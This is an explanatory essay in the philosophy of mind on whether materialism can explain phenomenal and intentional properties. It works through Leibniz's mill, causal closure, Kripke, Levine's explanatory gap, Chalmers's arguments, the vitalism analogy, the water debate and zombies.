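# Can materialism explain how physical systems come to have mental qualities?

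## What is materialism said to leave unexplained?

Materialism about the mind is the view that everything about minds is physical or fixed by the physical. "Fixed" means that nothing mental could have differed unless something physical had differed too, so a perfect physical copy of the whole world would contain the same beliefs, pains and moods as the original. Many writers call the view physicalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015) defines as the thesis that everything is physical. The logical positivists, who dismissed metaphysics as nonsense, distinguished the two terms, treating physicalism as a thesis about language and materialism as a metaphysical one. Few philosophers share their outlook now, which is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for why the words are used interchangeably.

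An old objection to materialism is that minds have at least two kinds of property that seem unlike anything in physics, and that no one has shown how molecules, neurons or computations come to have them.

One kind of mental quality is a phenomenal property, which is what it is like to be in a state, such as the hurt of a stubbed toe. To grasp the idea, Papineau, a committed materialist, suggests in his survey of the field, *The Problem of Consciousness*, comparing having one's eyes open with having them shut, or being awake with being under a general anaesthetic.

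The other kind is intentional. A mental state has an intentional property when it is about something, as the belief that Paris is crowded in August is about Paris. "Intentional" here does not mean "on purpose". The belief can be true or false, and it concerns a city that may be a thousand miles away. A neuron has a shape, a voltage and a position next to other neurons, and it is hard to see which of these could make it concern a city. Some states have both kinds of property, as when seeing a red bus feels a certain way and is also about the bus. Philosophers disagree on whether all conscious states are about something, so it is safer to start by treating the two as separate problems.

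### Leibniz's mill

The classic statement of the objection is in section 17 of Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Leibniz imagines a machine whose construction makes it think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor could inspect every wheel and lever, but would find "only parts that work upon one another" and never anything that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to something without parts, and that no machine could have it.

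Enlarging the machine removes the excuse that its parts are too small to see. Since only the scale has changed, whatever did the perceiving in the small machine should still be there in the large one. Lodge argues in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that the mill adds no premise of its own. It just makes vivid that a mechanical explanation can use only the sizes, shapes and motions of particles that push each other.

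Appealing to modern physics does not by itself answer the thought experiment, which did not depend on the parts being cogs. Matter is now understood to have charges, fields and chemical bonds as well as shapes and motions. But a visitor to an enlarged brain could watch charged atoms cross membranes and molecules drift over the gaps between cells, and still ask where the perception was. A materialist would have to say what the newer ingredients contribute that the older ones could not.

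In section 14, Leibniz defines "perception" as a passing state that represents many things within a single substance. He separates it from consciousness and criticises the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions of which we are unaware. So the mill was at least as much about representing as about feeling. Lodge notes that Leibniz was not consistent on this, and elsewhere he wrote that mechanism could not explain "sense and thought". Modern readers mostly use the mill to make a point about feeling, though the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has built a version of it around belief.

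Scholars also disagree about why Leibniz thought the visitor would fail. On Stewart Duncan's reading, Leibniz invites readers to try to conceive of an explanation and find that they cannot. Lodge leans towards a reading he developed with Marc Bobro, on which perception holds many things together in one, while a machine is always divisible into parts, so no description of a machine could include the unity that perception needs. Leibniz never mentions unity in section 17, which counts against this reading, although he does mention it in his definition of perception three sections earlier. If the argument rests on unity, materialists can reject a definite premise, and many would see no reason to think that only a partless thing can represent. If it rests on a failure to conceive of an explanation, its force depends on how much that failure proves.

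### Three claims of different strength

People who repeat Leibniz's mill argument often move between three claims without distinguishing them: that no one has yet explained how matter comes to feel or represent, that no one could explain it, and that materialism is therefore false.

Most materialists can agree that no one has yet explained how physical systems come to have mental qualities, because this is a claim about the current state of knowledge. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the relation between mind and body as a problem on which there is no universally accepted view. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in a line that Papineau quotes, wrote that we have "at present no conception" of how one event could have both physical and phenomenal aspects. The words "at present" limit his claim to what we understand now. Heredity was already a physical process in 1850, though no one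 could then explain how parents pass their traits to children.

To say that no one *could* explain it, one needs a reason to think the failure is permanent. In a 1702 reply to the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, which Lodge quotes, Leibniz wrote that failing to conceive of something does not prove it impossible "when the difficulty is only one of imagination, and not of understanding". One has to show where the thing conflicts with reason. He held elsewhere that we may deny what is absolutely unintelligible, but not what we merely do not understand. However, he gave no general test for telling these apart, as even Duncan concedes. Much of the modern debate looks like an attempt to supply one. The American philosopher Joseph Levine wrote of an "explanatory gap" between brain states and feelings, and the Australian philosopher David Chalmers named the "hard problem" of why brain processes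 come with experience. Both were trying to say how this failure differs from ordinary ignorance.

Concluding that materialism is false requires a further premise linking what can be explained to what is the case. Leibniz supplied one in a letter of 1669, where he wrote that we must not credit bodies with any property whose cause we cannot derive from their essence. On this principle, if perception does not follow from the nature of matter, then matter does not perceive. Lodge judges that most of Leibniz's opponents would have accepted the principle, although the English philosopher John Locke at least entertained the thought that God might have added the power of thinking to matter. A materialist today can reject it. Perhaps pains are brain states, and human beings are badly placed to see why, because of the limits of their intelligence or the way they think about their own experiences. Papineau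 says it is hardly in dispute that people feel something is missing from physical accounts of experience, but that philosophers disagree widely about what this feeling implies about experience itself.

Anyone who takes this last step also leaves something unexplained. Leibniz moved perception out of the machine and into simple substances, but he did not explain how a simple substance perceives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* classes him as a panpsychist, someone who believes that everything has a mind or something analogous to one. His position is coherent, but it removes the demand for an explanation by treating perception as basic, and a critic of materialism who follows him should admit this.

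### Why any feeling, and why this feeling?

Suppose that a scientist explains a pain by the firing of certain neurons. Two questions tend to follow. Why does the firing feel like anything at all? And why does it feel like pain, rather than, in Papineau's example, a pleasant sense of floating? (Papineau thinks that people go on asking these things only because they have not really accepted that the pain *is* the firing. That is a substantial reply, and it needs arguing for.)

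A theory that explains which systems have experiences might not explain what those experiences are like, and vice versa, though the two kinds of theory are easily confused. For example, a theory could establish that all and only systems with a certain kind of feedback in their circuits have experiences, yet leave open whether a given animal feels warmth, an itch or something no human has ever felt. A theory of colour vision could match each shade to a pattern of brain activity, and explain why orange looks more like red than like blue by how similar the patterns are. This would be a real achievement, but it would assume, without explaining, that whoever has these patterns experiences anything at all.

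Intentional properties raise the same two questions. Why is a brain state about anything, and why is it about Paris rather than Lyon?

*AI and Consciousness* describes a productive search in neuroscience for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain states that go along with particular levels and contents of experience, with medical uses in anaesthesia, sleep and disorders of consciousness. More of this work would not necessarily answer both questions.

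A complete table matching every type of brain state with the experience that goes with it would not, at least by itself, explain why there is any experience at all, or why each brain state goes with one experience and not another. The table would still be very useful. For example, a doctor could look up whether an unresponsive patient was in pain.

The table also does not show which theory of the mind is correct. A dualist, who takes experiences to be separate from the physical, may hold that brain states produce them according to regular laws. A materialist may hold that the two columns list the same things under two names. Both expect the same table. Many materialists argue that their theory is simpler or fits better with the rest of science, but then their case rests on that argument rather than on the table.

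### Why many philosophers are materialists anyway

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the dominance of physicalism in philosophy to around the 1960s, and names the causal argument as one major reason. The argument is short. In the version that appears in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, it runs roughly like this:

1. Mental events have physical effects.
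2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not systematically have two sufficient causes.
4. So mental events are physical events.

When a headache makes someone reach for an aspirin, the arm moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and the nerves fire because of earlier electrical and chemical events in the brain. These physical causes are enough to produce the movement. If the headache were something over and above them, the movement would have two complete causes, like a target hit at the same instant by two marksmen acting independently. That coincidence could happen once, but people act on their experiences all day long, so it would have to happen every time they did, which *Exclusion Problem* calls "widespread and systematic" overdetermination. It is much easier to believe that the headache is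 part of the physical chain. The same reasoning applies to intentional states, such as a decision to throw a ball.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts the ways of resisting the argument by what each must give up. Epiphenomenalists deny that mental events have physical effects and treat experience as a by-product that does nothing. Awkwardly, this means that headaches play no part in making anyone complain of a headache and, as Papineau points out, that conscious experience has no influence on epiphenomenalists' own opinions. Compatibilists accept that a mental event and a physical event can both cause the same movement without competing. Some materialists take this route because they think mental events depend entirely on physical ones without being strictly identical to them. For them, the conclusion in step 4 is stronger than it needs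 to be. Interactionist dualists, who follow Descartes in thinking that a separate mind acts on the body, deny that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.

The argument depends mainly on that premise, known as causal closure, which is more recent than one might expect. According to Papineau's history of the idea, orthodox science from Newton until the twentieth century allowed that chemical, magnetic, vital and even mental forces could move matter. In the middle of the twentieth century, a detailed understanding of how neurons work persuaded most scientists that there were no special mental forces, and the familiar arguments for physicalism all date from about then. Closure does not require strict determinism, since it can be stated as the claim that earlier physical events fix the chances of later ones.

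Physics alone does not seem to guarantee causal closure. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that the totality of physical truths does not entail closure, using cases of double prevention, in which one event brings about another by stopping something that would have prevented it. For example, a guard who stops an intruder from disrupting a concert lets the music continue without adding any energy to it. In the same way, a non-physical cause might affect the body without breaking any conservation law. In *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, Lowe argues that even the strongest plausible closure principles are consistent with some forms of dualism on which minds emerge in the course of nature.

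These objections show that closure is an empirical claim that could be wrong, and that its exact wording matters. They give no positive reason to think that any nerve cell has ever fired because of something non-physical. But Papineau's own remark that scientists who study neural processes "take it as given" that the causes are electromagnetic and chemical describes a working assumption, not an established result. The premise seems well supported but not proven.

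Even if the causal argument is sound, it gives the visitor in the mill a reason to believe *that* a headache is physical without explaining *how* a physical thing can hurt. This gap makes the problem hard to resolve. Chalmers argues in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* that to find a place for consciousness in the natural order, we must revise our conception of either consciousness or nature.

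Three families of theory address how the mental fits into the physical world. Functionalism defines a mental state by its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects within a system. Pain, for example, is whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, complaint and avoidance. On identity theory, each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H2O. Emergentism treats mental properties as new properties that appear when matter is organised in the right way. Whether it counts as materialism depends on whether one could in principle derive those properties from the parts.

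### What philosophers believe

The best figures come from a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran in late 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are for respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

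| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 16.6% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 29.1% | 1,020 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 8.0% | 998 |
| Zombies | conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 24.2% | 1,610 |

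A zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible ought to reject materialism, because a person and their zombie duplicate would differ mentally but not physically. Eliminativists hold that consciousness, as people ordinarily think of it, does not exist.

Physicalism had a narrow majority, at 51.9%, and no single theory of consciousness came close to one. A larger share, 62.4%, think there is a hard problem. These figures add up to well over 100%, so unless the smaller group who answered the question about the hard problem was very unusual, a fair number of philosophers must believe both that consciousness is physical and that it poses a special problem. That is what one would expect if the causal argument persuades people without removing their puzzlement. Opinion on what grounds intentional properties was even more scattered.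 Of 717 respondents, 34.7% chose causal or teleological relations (roughly, a state's causal links to things or its biological function), and no other answer got much above 15%.

These figures call for some caution because the respondents were mostly analytic philosophers who publish in English. When the organisers reweighted the answers to correct for gender and specialism, support for physicalism fell from 50.4% to 48.5%, including those who skipped the question in the total. Support in comparable departments changed little over time, from 56.5% in 2009 to 57.4% in 2020. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers and the American public, still relied on the 2020 figures for philosophers' views on physicalism.

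*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked laypeople the same questions about consciousness and digestion: whether each consists of physical stuff, whether physical stuff is necessary and sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. Participants generally took digestion to be physical. Their answers about consciousness were mixed, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended to give non-physicalist ones. As the paper says, such intuitions cannot settle what consciousness is, but the comparison is useful because people generally don't have the same doubts about whether digestion is physical, though it is also something bodies do.

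## Why does explaining pain seem different from explaining heat or water?

Dualists and materialists expect the same table pairing every brain state with its experience, so the table would not settle what minds are. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2000), in *L'émergence, les modèles de réduction et le mental*, makes a related complaint about how philosophers used to understand reduction, the explanation of one kind of thing in terms of what underlies it. On the model that Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, developed in the 1950s and 1960s, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's laws plus "bridge laws" that link the two vocabularies. A bridge law for psychology might be that someone has a headache if and only if their brain is in state B. Kim objects that such laws are too easy to accept. Spinoza, who took mind and body to be two aspects of one substance, could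 have accepted any number of them, and so could Leibniz, who held that God had set minds and bodies running in step.

Kim's alternative, functional reduction, has three steps:

1. Define the thing by its functional role.
2. Find out what fills that role.
3. Explain how it does so.

If all three succeed, we don't have to assume the bridge law. Someone who knows that heat is whatever plays a certain role, and that molecular motion plays that role, can deduce that heat is molecular motion.

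### Heat, worked through

The stock philosophical example is that heat is the motion of molecules. (A physicist would want to distinguish heat from temperature, and would say that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average energy of its molecules' motion. The looser wording does no harm here.)

Heat expands the mercury in a thermometer, makes some gases rise, raises the pressure of a gas in a sealed container, passes from hotter things to cooler ones and gives people sensations of warmth. This is roughly its functional role. In the nineteenth century, physicists found that the random motion of molecules fills this role. The reduction is convincing because one can show how molecular motion does each of these things.

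Take N molecules, each of mass m, in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed u bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a push of 2mu. It then has to travel to the far wall and back, a distance of 2L, before it hits the same wall again, and this takes a time of 2L/u. So its average force on the wall is 2mu divided by 2L/u, or mu²/L. To get the pressure, add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L². Since the molecules move in three dimensions and favour none of them, the average of u² is a third of the average of v², where v is a molecule's overall speed. The result is

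PV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩

where P is the pressure, V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v². Experimenters had already found, simply by measuring gases, that PV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. The two formulas agree if

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

which means that temperature is proportional to the average energy of the molecules' motion.

Molecular motion explains much of what heat does. In a sealed container, faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. If the gas can expand, it has fewer molecules per litre than the cooler gas around it, so it is lighter and floats upwards. Fast molecules tend to lose energy when they collide with slow ones, which is why heat passes from hot things to cold ones. When a thermometer warms, the atoms in its mercury jostle harder and take up more room, so the mercury rises.

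Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, uses heat as an example of a complete explanation. He argues that before anyone discovered what heat was, people had no notion of it beyond its functional role. So once they understood how molecules play that role, there was nothing more about heat to understand.

The physical theory of heat does not explain why warmth feels as it does. Chalmers points out in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that physicists have reasonably put this question off until someone has a theory of consciousness, since "One need not explain everything at once."

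### The same steps with pain

Pain's functional role is to be caused by injury and to cause wincing and avoidance. By convention, philosophers use the firing of C-fibres as the example of a physical process that plays this role. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the body towards the spinal cord, so their firing is at most part of the process, but any other process in the nervous system would serve equally well as the example. In Levine's sketch of the mechanism, a sharp piece of metal pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off the movements that get the body out of the way.

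With enough detail, this would complete all three steps and explain everything that pain does, but it still wouldn't seem to explain why pain hurts.

Explaining pain seems different from explaining heat because people use the word "pain" to mean something that feels a certain way, as well as something with a certain functional role. Physicists could explain heat and set aside the feeling of warmth as an effect that heat has on observers. Nobody can set aside the hurt of pain like this, because the hurt is what we want to explain.

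Kim ended up agreeing, although he was a physicalist by temperament. In a passage that Earley quotes in *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry*, Kim holds that the intrinsic properties of qualia are "not functionalizable" and so are irreducible. He makes an exception for some relational facts about qualia, which seem to include the fact that someone can tell two shades apart. Given the causal argument, he also concludes that the irreducible part has no effect on the physical world.

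The three steps do not establish that pain is nothing more than its role, though a functionalist might insist that it is. If the functionalist is right about what pain is, the reduction is complete, and people who ask why it hurts are confused.

### Could there be C-fibre firing without pain?

In *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1980) put the contrast between heat and pain in terms of what is possible. His argument relies on rigid designators, which are terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation where they pick out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else might have invented them. The statement that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals is therefore true but could have been false. If both terms in a true identity are rigid, however, they pick out the same thing in every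 situation where they pick out anything, so the identity could not have been false.

According to Kripke, "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are all rigid, meaning that each refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. So if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could exist without the other. Many identity theorists at the time thought that the identity of pain with a brain state was contingent, and so accepted that one might have existed without the other. Kripke argued that they could not consistently accept this, because if the firing could exist without the pain, the two are not identical.

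The apparent possibility of C-fibre firing without pain does not yet refute the identity theory. Heat also seems as if it might have turned out to be something other than molecular motion, though Kripke thinks it could not have been. Perhaps the apparent possibility in the case of pain is an illusion of the same kind.

Kripke explains why it wrongly seems that heat and molecular motion could exist without each other. People identify heat by the sensation it gives them, and heat might not have produced that sensation. There could have been creatures who felt nothing near fast-moving molecules, or who got the sensation of warmth from something else. These situations are possible, but people misdescribe them as separating heat from molecular motion, when they only separate heat from the sensation of heat.

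Someone may also seem to imagine C-fibres firing without pain. To explain this away in the same way, the identity theorist would have to say that the pain is present without feeling like pain. But people pick out pain by how it feels, not by a sensation it happens to produce, and for Kripke something is pain if and only if it feels like pain.

He illustrates this with God creating the world. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. To have the heat *felt* as heat, he must also create creatures who sense it. To make C-fibre firing, he only has to create creatures with C-fibres. If he must do something more to make them feel the firing as pain "and not as a tickle, or as warmth, or as nothing", then pain is not the same thing as the firing.

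A materialist could reply that a brain state is a pain only because of its functional role, so the same state could have existed without being a pain. Kripke calls this "self-evidently absurd", because it implies that someone's present toothache could have existed without being a mental state at all. A materialist could also allow unfelt pains, since a soldier who notices his wound only after the battle may say that it had been hurting all along. But the same problem probably arises for the *feeling* of pain, because one can ask whether C-fibres could fire without it.

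*Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* questions whether the identities proposed for heat and pain differ as Kripke says. If they do not, identity theorists can avoid his conclusion, though they would still need arguments for their own view.

Kripke was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He granted that the failure of the usual moves was "no proof that no moves are available", and concluded that his arguments counted "heavily against the usual forms of materialism". That conclusion is about as strong as his arguments support. He shows that one way of explaining away an appearance works for heat but not for pain. The appearance in the case of pain could still be an illusion for some other reason.

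### Levine's explanatory gap

Levine thought that Kripke had noticed something important but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Kripke himself had stressed that things can seem possible without being so, which lets a materialist admit that C-fibre firing without pain seems possible and deny that it is. Levine accepts that one can "stand pat" in this way, but he wants to know why the appearance of possibility goes away for heat once people describe properly what they are imagining, but remains for pain.

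He answers that identifying heat with molecular motion explains everything about heat that needed explaining, whereas nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit the hurt of pain better than it would fit some other feeling. In his clearer example, ripe apples and cucumbers set off different processes in the eye and brain, and they look different. But we can just as easily imagine the cucumber process going with the look of the apple, and vice versa. The physical difference does not explain why each process has its own look rather than the other.

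For Levine, a feeling seems able to occur without its brain process, or the process without the feeling, because we can't explain why they go together. He compares this to John Locke's view that God arbitrarily attached sensations to the motions of particles. As long as the connection between a feeling and a brain process seems arbitrary, "imagination will pry them apart".

Levine's argument depends on a demanding notion of explanation. If explaining a fact just meant deducing it from general principles and the circumstances, "pain is C-fibre firing" would be enough to explain pain, because anyone who added it to the facts about a person's nerves could deduce that the person was in pain. Levine says we still lack an account that makes the connection between pain and C-fibre firing intelligible, and he admits that he has no theory of what intelligibility is.

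Levine himself raises an objection to this. The gravitational constant fixes how strongly masses attract each other. Nobody can derive its value from more basic laws, and Levine accepts it as a brute fact. Why not accept the link between C-fibre firing and pain as a brute fact too?

He replies that it would be odd for the feel of pain to be a brute fact. Gravity acts between any two bits of matter, but consciousness occurs only in highly organised systems, and he thinks materialists are committed to explaining whatever happens in such systems by mechanisms in fundamental physical terms. A materialist who treats the feel of pain as a brute fact, like the gravitational constant, has given up on that commitment.

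The reply works against materialists who accept that commitment. It does not work against people who, like Chalmers, think experience is a basic part of nature, since they expect brute facts about it. It also will not persuade a materialist who thinks it is a mistake to ask for an explanation of an identity, although that materialist still has to say why no such question remains about heat, which is also one side of an identity.

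### Which identity is the true one?

Levine also concludes that even if pain is identical with some physical state, nobody could find out which one.

Suppose that whenever human beings feel pain, their C-fibres fire. Suppose also that there are aliens who wince, complain and avoid injury as humans do, but whose nervous system is hydraulic, so that injury opens what Levine calls D-valves. The aliens feel no pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is the state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves open. The human evidence and the aliens' behaviour fit both hypotheses equally well.

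Physicists who understand how molecular motion plays the role of heat in a gas know what to look for in a liquid. Levine says that if people similarly knew which properties of C-fibre firing explained why it hurts, they could check whether open D-valves had them too. Without that explanation, there is no way to decide how similar to a human being a creature must be to feel pain. Defining pain by functional organisation does not avoid the question, because one can still ask how similar the organisation has to be.

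The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker suggested a rule that would exclude either-or states. Under this rule, if C-fibre firing alone explains the effects of pain in humans, then it alone is a candidate for being pain in them. Levine objects that Shoemaker assumes a state's causal role determines how it feels, which is the point in dispute.

Levine calls this "a very undesirable consequence of materialism", but the corollary seems to show that pain in very different creatures is a hard problem for everyone, including dualists. A dualist who believes in laws connecting brain states with experiences has to find out whether those laws cover only C-fibres or D-valves as well, and has the same evidence as a materialist.

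Levine did not conclude that materialism is false, as he said at the start of the paper. Ten years later, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), he separated two meanings of the complaint that a physical theory leaves out experience. It could mean that experience is something over and above what the theory describes, or that the theory does not let us explain experience. He thinks the usual arguments show only the second, which he still counts as "a deep inadequacy" in physicalist theories.

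### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers gives a general reason, which Levine does not, why physical explanation should fail with experience in particular. He argues that physics describes the world in terms of structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and how that arrangement changes. It describes even properties like mass and charge through the mathematical form of their values and their effects on other things. We can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics from such a description. Facts about how experiences feel are not facts of that kind, so he concludes that we cannot deduce them from physics.

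Chalmers's argument is like Leibniz's mill, but it doesn't depend on mechanical parts. He thinks charges, fields and chemical bonds, like cogs, involve only structures and how they change. He expects the same of future physics. Relativity and quantum mechanics were strange, but they introduced only new structures and new rules for how those structures change.

Complexity does not obviously help to explain pain. A hurricane is a surprising product of air and water vapour, but it is a pattern of movement, and we can understand in principle how small movements add up to a large one. Chalmers says that an explanation needs a "conceptual hook". The concept of life offers one, because to be alive is, roughly, to grow, reproduce, use energy and so on, and a physical description could show a system doing all of these. He finds no such hook in the concept of experience.

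Many materialists hope to explain experience in terms of representation, on the grounds that conscious states represent things and that representing is a function. Chalmers thinks this argument uses "represent" in two senses. In one sense, a system represents an obstacle if it responds to it suitably, for example by steering around it. Physics can explain this, but that does not explain experience. In the other sense, to represent an obstacle is to have an experience *as of* an obstacle. Explaining this would explain experience, but physics has not done so. Chalmers gives a similar answer to people who point out that experiences have their own structure, with orange more like red than like blue. He agrees, but says this structure consists of likenesses between feelings, and someone could know every spatial and mathematical structure in the brain without knowing about it.

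The premises of the structure-and-dynamics argument are hard to state exactly. Roelofs's *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* describes an objection by Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers. They object that Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but elsewhere defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. On that definition, some structural truths already involve experience, so one can trivially deduce truths about consciousness from them. Roelofs thinks a small, principled change to the premise solves this.

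A larger doubt is whether physics describes everything about matter. If physics describes only what mass does, mass may also have an intrinsic nature, and perhaps experience depends on that nature. Chalmers takes this idea seriously, and it is compatible with his argument. However, most materialists did not have hidden natures in mind when they said the mind was physical.

### Was life once just as puzzling?

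These arguments may resemble the vitalists' mistaken claim that physics and chemistry alone could never account for living things. Biologists no longer worry about a gap between molecules and life. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who accepts all the explanations of growth, reproduction and repair but complains that nobody has touched the "hard problem" of life itself. This person would be confused, and Dennett suggests that people who keep asking about consciousness after scientists have explained what brains do are making the same mistake.

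Chalmers replies that the vitalist had to be imaginary because hardly any real vitalists argued that way. Vitalists doubted that physical mechanisms could perform complicated functions such as reproduction and adaptation, and they lost their reason for doubt when biologists found the mechanisms. With consciousness, the question is why performing the functions comes with experience, and one could still ask it if every mechanism were known.

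The English philosopher C. D. Broad, writing in 1925, is a useful test case because he was a vitalist who also thought consciousness was a problem. As Chalmers describes him, he thought "being alive" just meant behaving in certain ways. He doubted that mechanisms could produce that behaviour, but he thought that consciousness, unlike life, involved a further property to explain.

The philosopher Paul Churchland drew an analogy with light. Someone might once have argued that a theory of electromagnetic waves left out "luminescence", since one can imagine a dark universe with all the same waves. But such a universe makes sense only if nobody in it *sees* anything. The example gets its plausibility from the experience of seeing, which is the thing in dispute.

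Chalmers seems to be right that the two puzzles differ, and that this defeats the simplest form of the analogy. The history still gives some reason for modesty, because vitalists were confident about what matter could not do, and confidence of this kind has often been wrong. What people think needs explaining can also change as they learn more. A materialist could say that the view of experience as something beyond all the functions is itself a theory, which might be abandoned as the vital force was.

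Dennett goes further, reporting that when he examines his own experience he finds only reactions and abilities to explain. Chalmers considers this close to a plain denial of the obvious and says that materialists who agree with Dennett are a distinct minority. Answers about the hard problem in the PhilPapers survey suggest that the minority is not tiny, though.

### Do the facts about water follow from physics?

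The contrast assumes that the facts about heat and water can be deduced from physics. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker denied this in a 1999 paper. If they are right, the facts about water can't be deduced from microphysics any more than the facts about pain can, and since this leads nobody to think that water is non-physical, it shouldn't lead anyone to think that pain is. Polger explains in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that philosophers of mind have spent so much effort on water because some of the best-known arguments against physicalism depend on the contrast with cases like it.

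The question is one of a priori entailment, which is when someone who grasps the concepts could get from one set of truths to another by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend the entailment for water. Microphysics on its own is not enough, they concede, so they start from four kinds of truth:

- P, all the truths of microphysics, including its laws.
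- T, a "that's all" clause, which adds that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require. It excludes angels, for example.
- I, a location clause, like the "you are here" marker on a map.
- Q, all the truths about what experiences people and other creatures have.

From the position, velocity and mass of every particle, an ideal reasoner could work out the shape, movement and composition of every large object. Given Q and I as well, the reasoner could work out how these objects look and feel to people. The reasoner would then know that a certain liquid fills the lakes, falls as rain, looks clear, quenches thirst and consists of H2O molecules. Anyone who had the concept of water and knew all that could tell that the liquid was water without further experiment. Chalmers and Jackson imagine someone with no other evidence who could find the water by using a machine that stores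 these truths, does the calculations and displays the results.

The list includes Q, the facts about experience, because people recognise water partly by how it looks and tastes. The claim is that water poses no further mystery if one grants those facts, not that physics alone yields the facts about water. Chalmers and Jackson leave open whether physics yields Q.

One of Block and Stalnaker's several objections is that nobody can define "water" in microphysical terms. Chalmers and Jackson agree, but say that entailment does not require a definition. For example, suppose Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but by luck Brown is in Barcelona. People who hear this story can tell that Smith's belief is true but is not knowledge, even though philosophers have failed for decades to agree on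 a definition of knowledge.

Block and Stalnaker also imagine "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that exists alongside molecular motion and does everything it does. Microphysics alone does not exclude ghost heat, so it does not entail that heat is just molecular motion. The "that's all" clause rules ghost heat out. The location clause addresses the related worry that someone who read a microphysical description of boiling water could not tell whether it applied to the stuff around her or to a similar liquid on a distant planet.

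Their best objection is that when philosophers judge from the armchair what would count as water, they may be drawing on everything they have learned about the world, such as that it contains natural kinds and that simple theories tend to be true. Then the judgement is not really a priori. Chalmers and Jackson answer that people can also judge what would count as water in an imagined world where these background beliefs are false, and a belief cannot justify a conclusion about a situation in which it is false. So, they argue, experience may have helped to give people the concept, but it does not justify the judgement. The reply is clever, but it will not convince philosophers who follow W. V. Quine in rejecting any sharp line between what belongs to a concept and what people have learned about the world.

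Block and Stalnaker also deny that reduction needs entailment. They say scientists notice that two things go together, conclude that they are identical because that is the simplest hypothesis, and then use the identity in explanations. They think scientists could do this for pain as well as for water. Chalmers and Jackson reply that someone who knew all the underlying truths could deduce that water is H2O, whereas on this proposal nobody could deduce that pain is C-fibre firing. They argue that we would have to add this identity to our theory as an extra principle, as a dualist adds a psychophysical law, so an explanatory gap would remain.

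The outcome of this dispute matters less than one might expect, because many materialists accept the contrast between water and experience. Papineau agrees that a complete inventory of physical truths would show that H2O plays the role of water, and that no such deduction is possible for experience if people do not think of their experiences in terms of causal roles. He remains a materialist, and calls this combination the standard view among materialist philosophers of mind. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the contrast with water disappears. Even if Chalmers and Jackson are right, opponents of materialism still have to show that what cannot be deduced from physics is not physical.

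### Zombies

The zombie argument is an attempt to show exactly that. In Chalmers's version, it goes roughly like this:

1. It is conceivable that all the physical truths hold and that nobody has any experience.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.

Materialists can hardly object to the last premise, since they hold that physical truths determine the mental ones. The first premise is close to what Levine had already said. The new part of the argument is the step from conceivable to possible, which plays the same role as Leibniz's principle that bodies have no properties we cannot derive from their nature.

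Chalmers calls something conceivable only if no contradiction would come to light however well someone reasoned about it. Being able to picture it is not enough. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number, and he presumably found nothing incoherent in the idea, but it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Some materialists think the idea of zombies contains a similar undiscovered contradiction. Robert Van Gulick, for example, has suggested that zombies will no longer be conceivable once there is a good explanation of consciousness. Chalmers replies that it is unclear how an explanation could have this effect unless it shows that experience is a matter of function after all, or goes beyond structure and dynamics. This reply is only as strong as the structure-and-dynamics argument it relies on.

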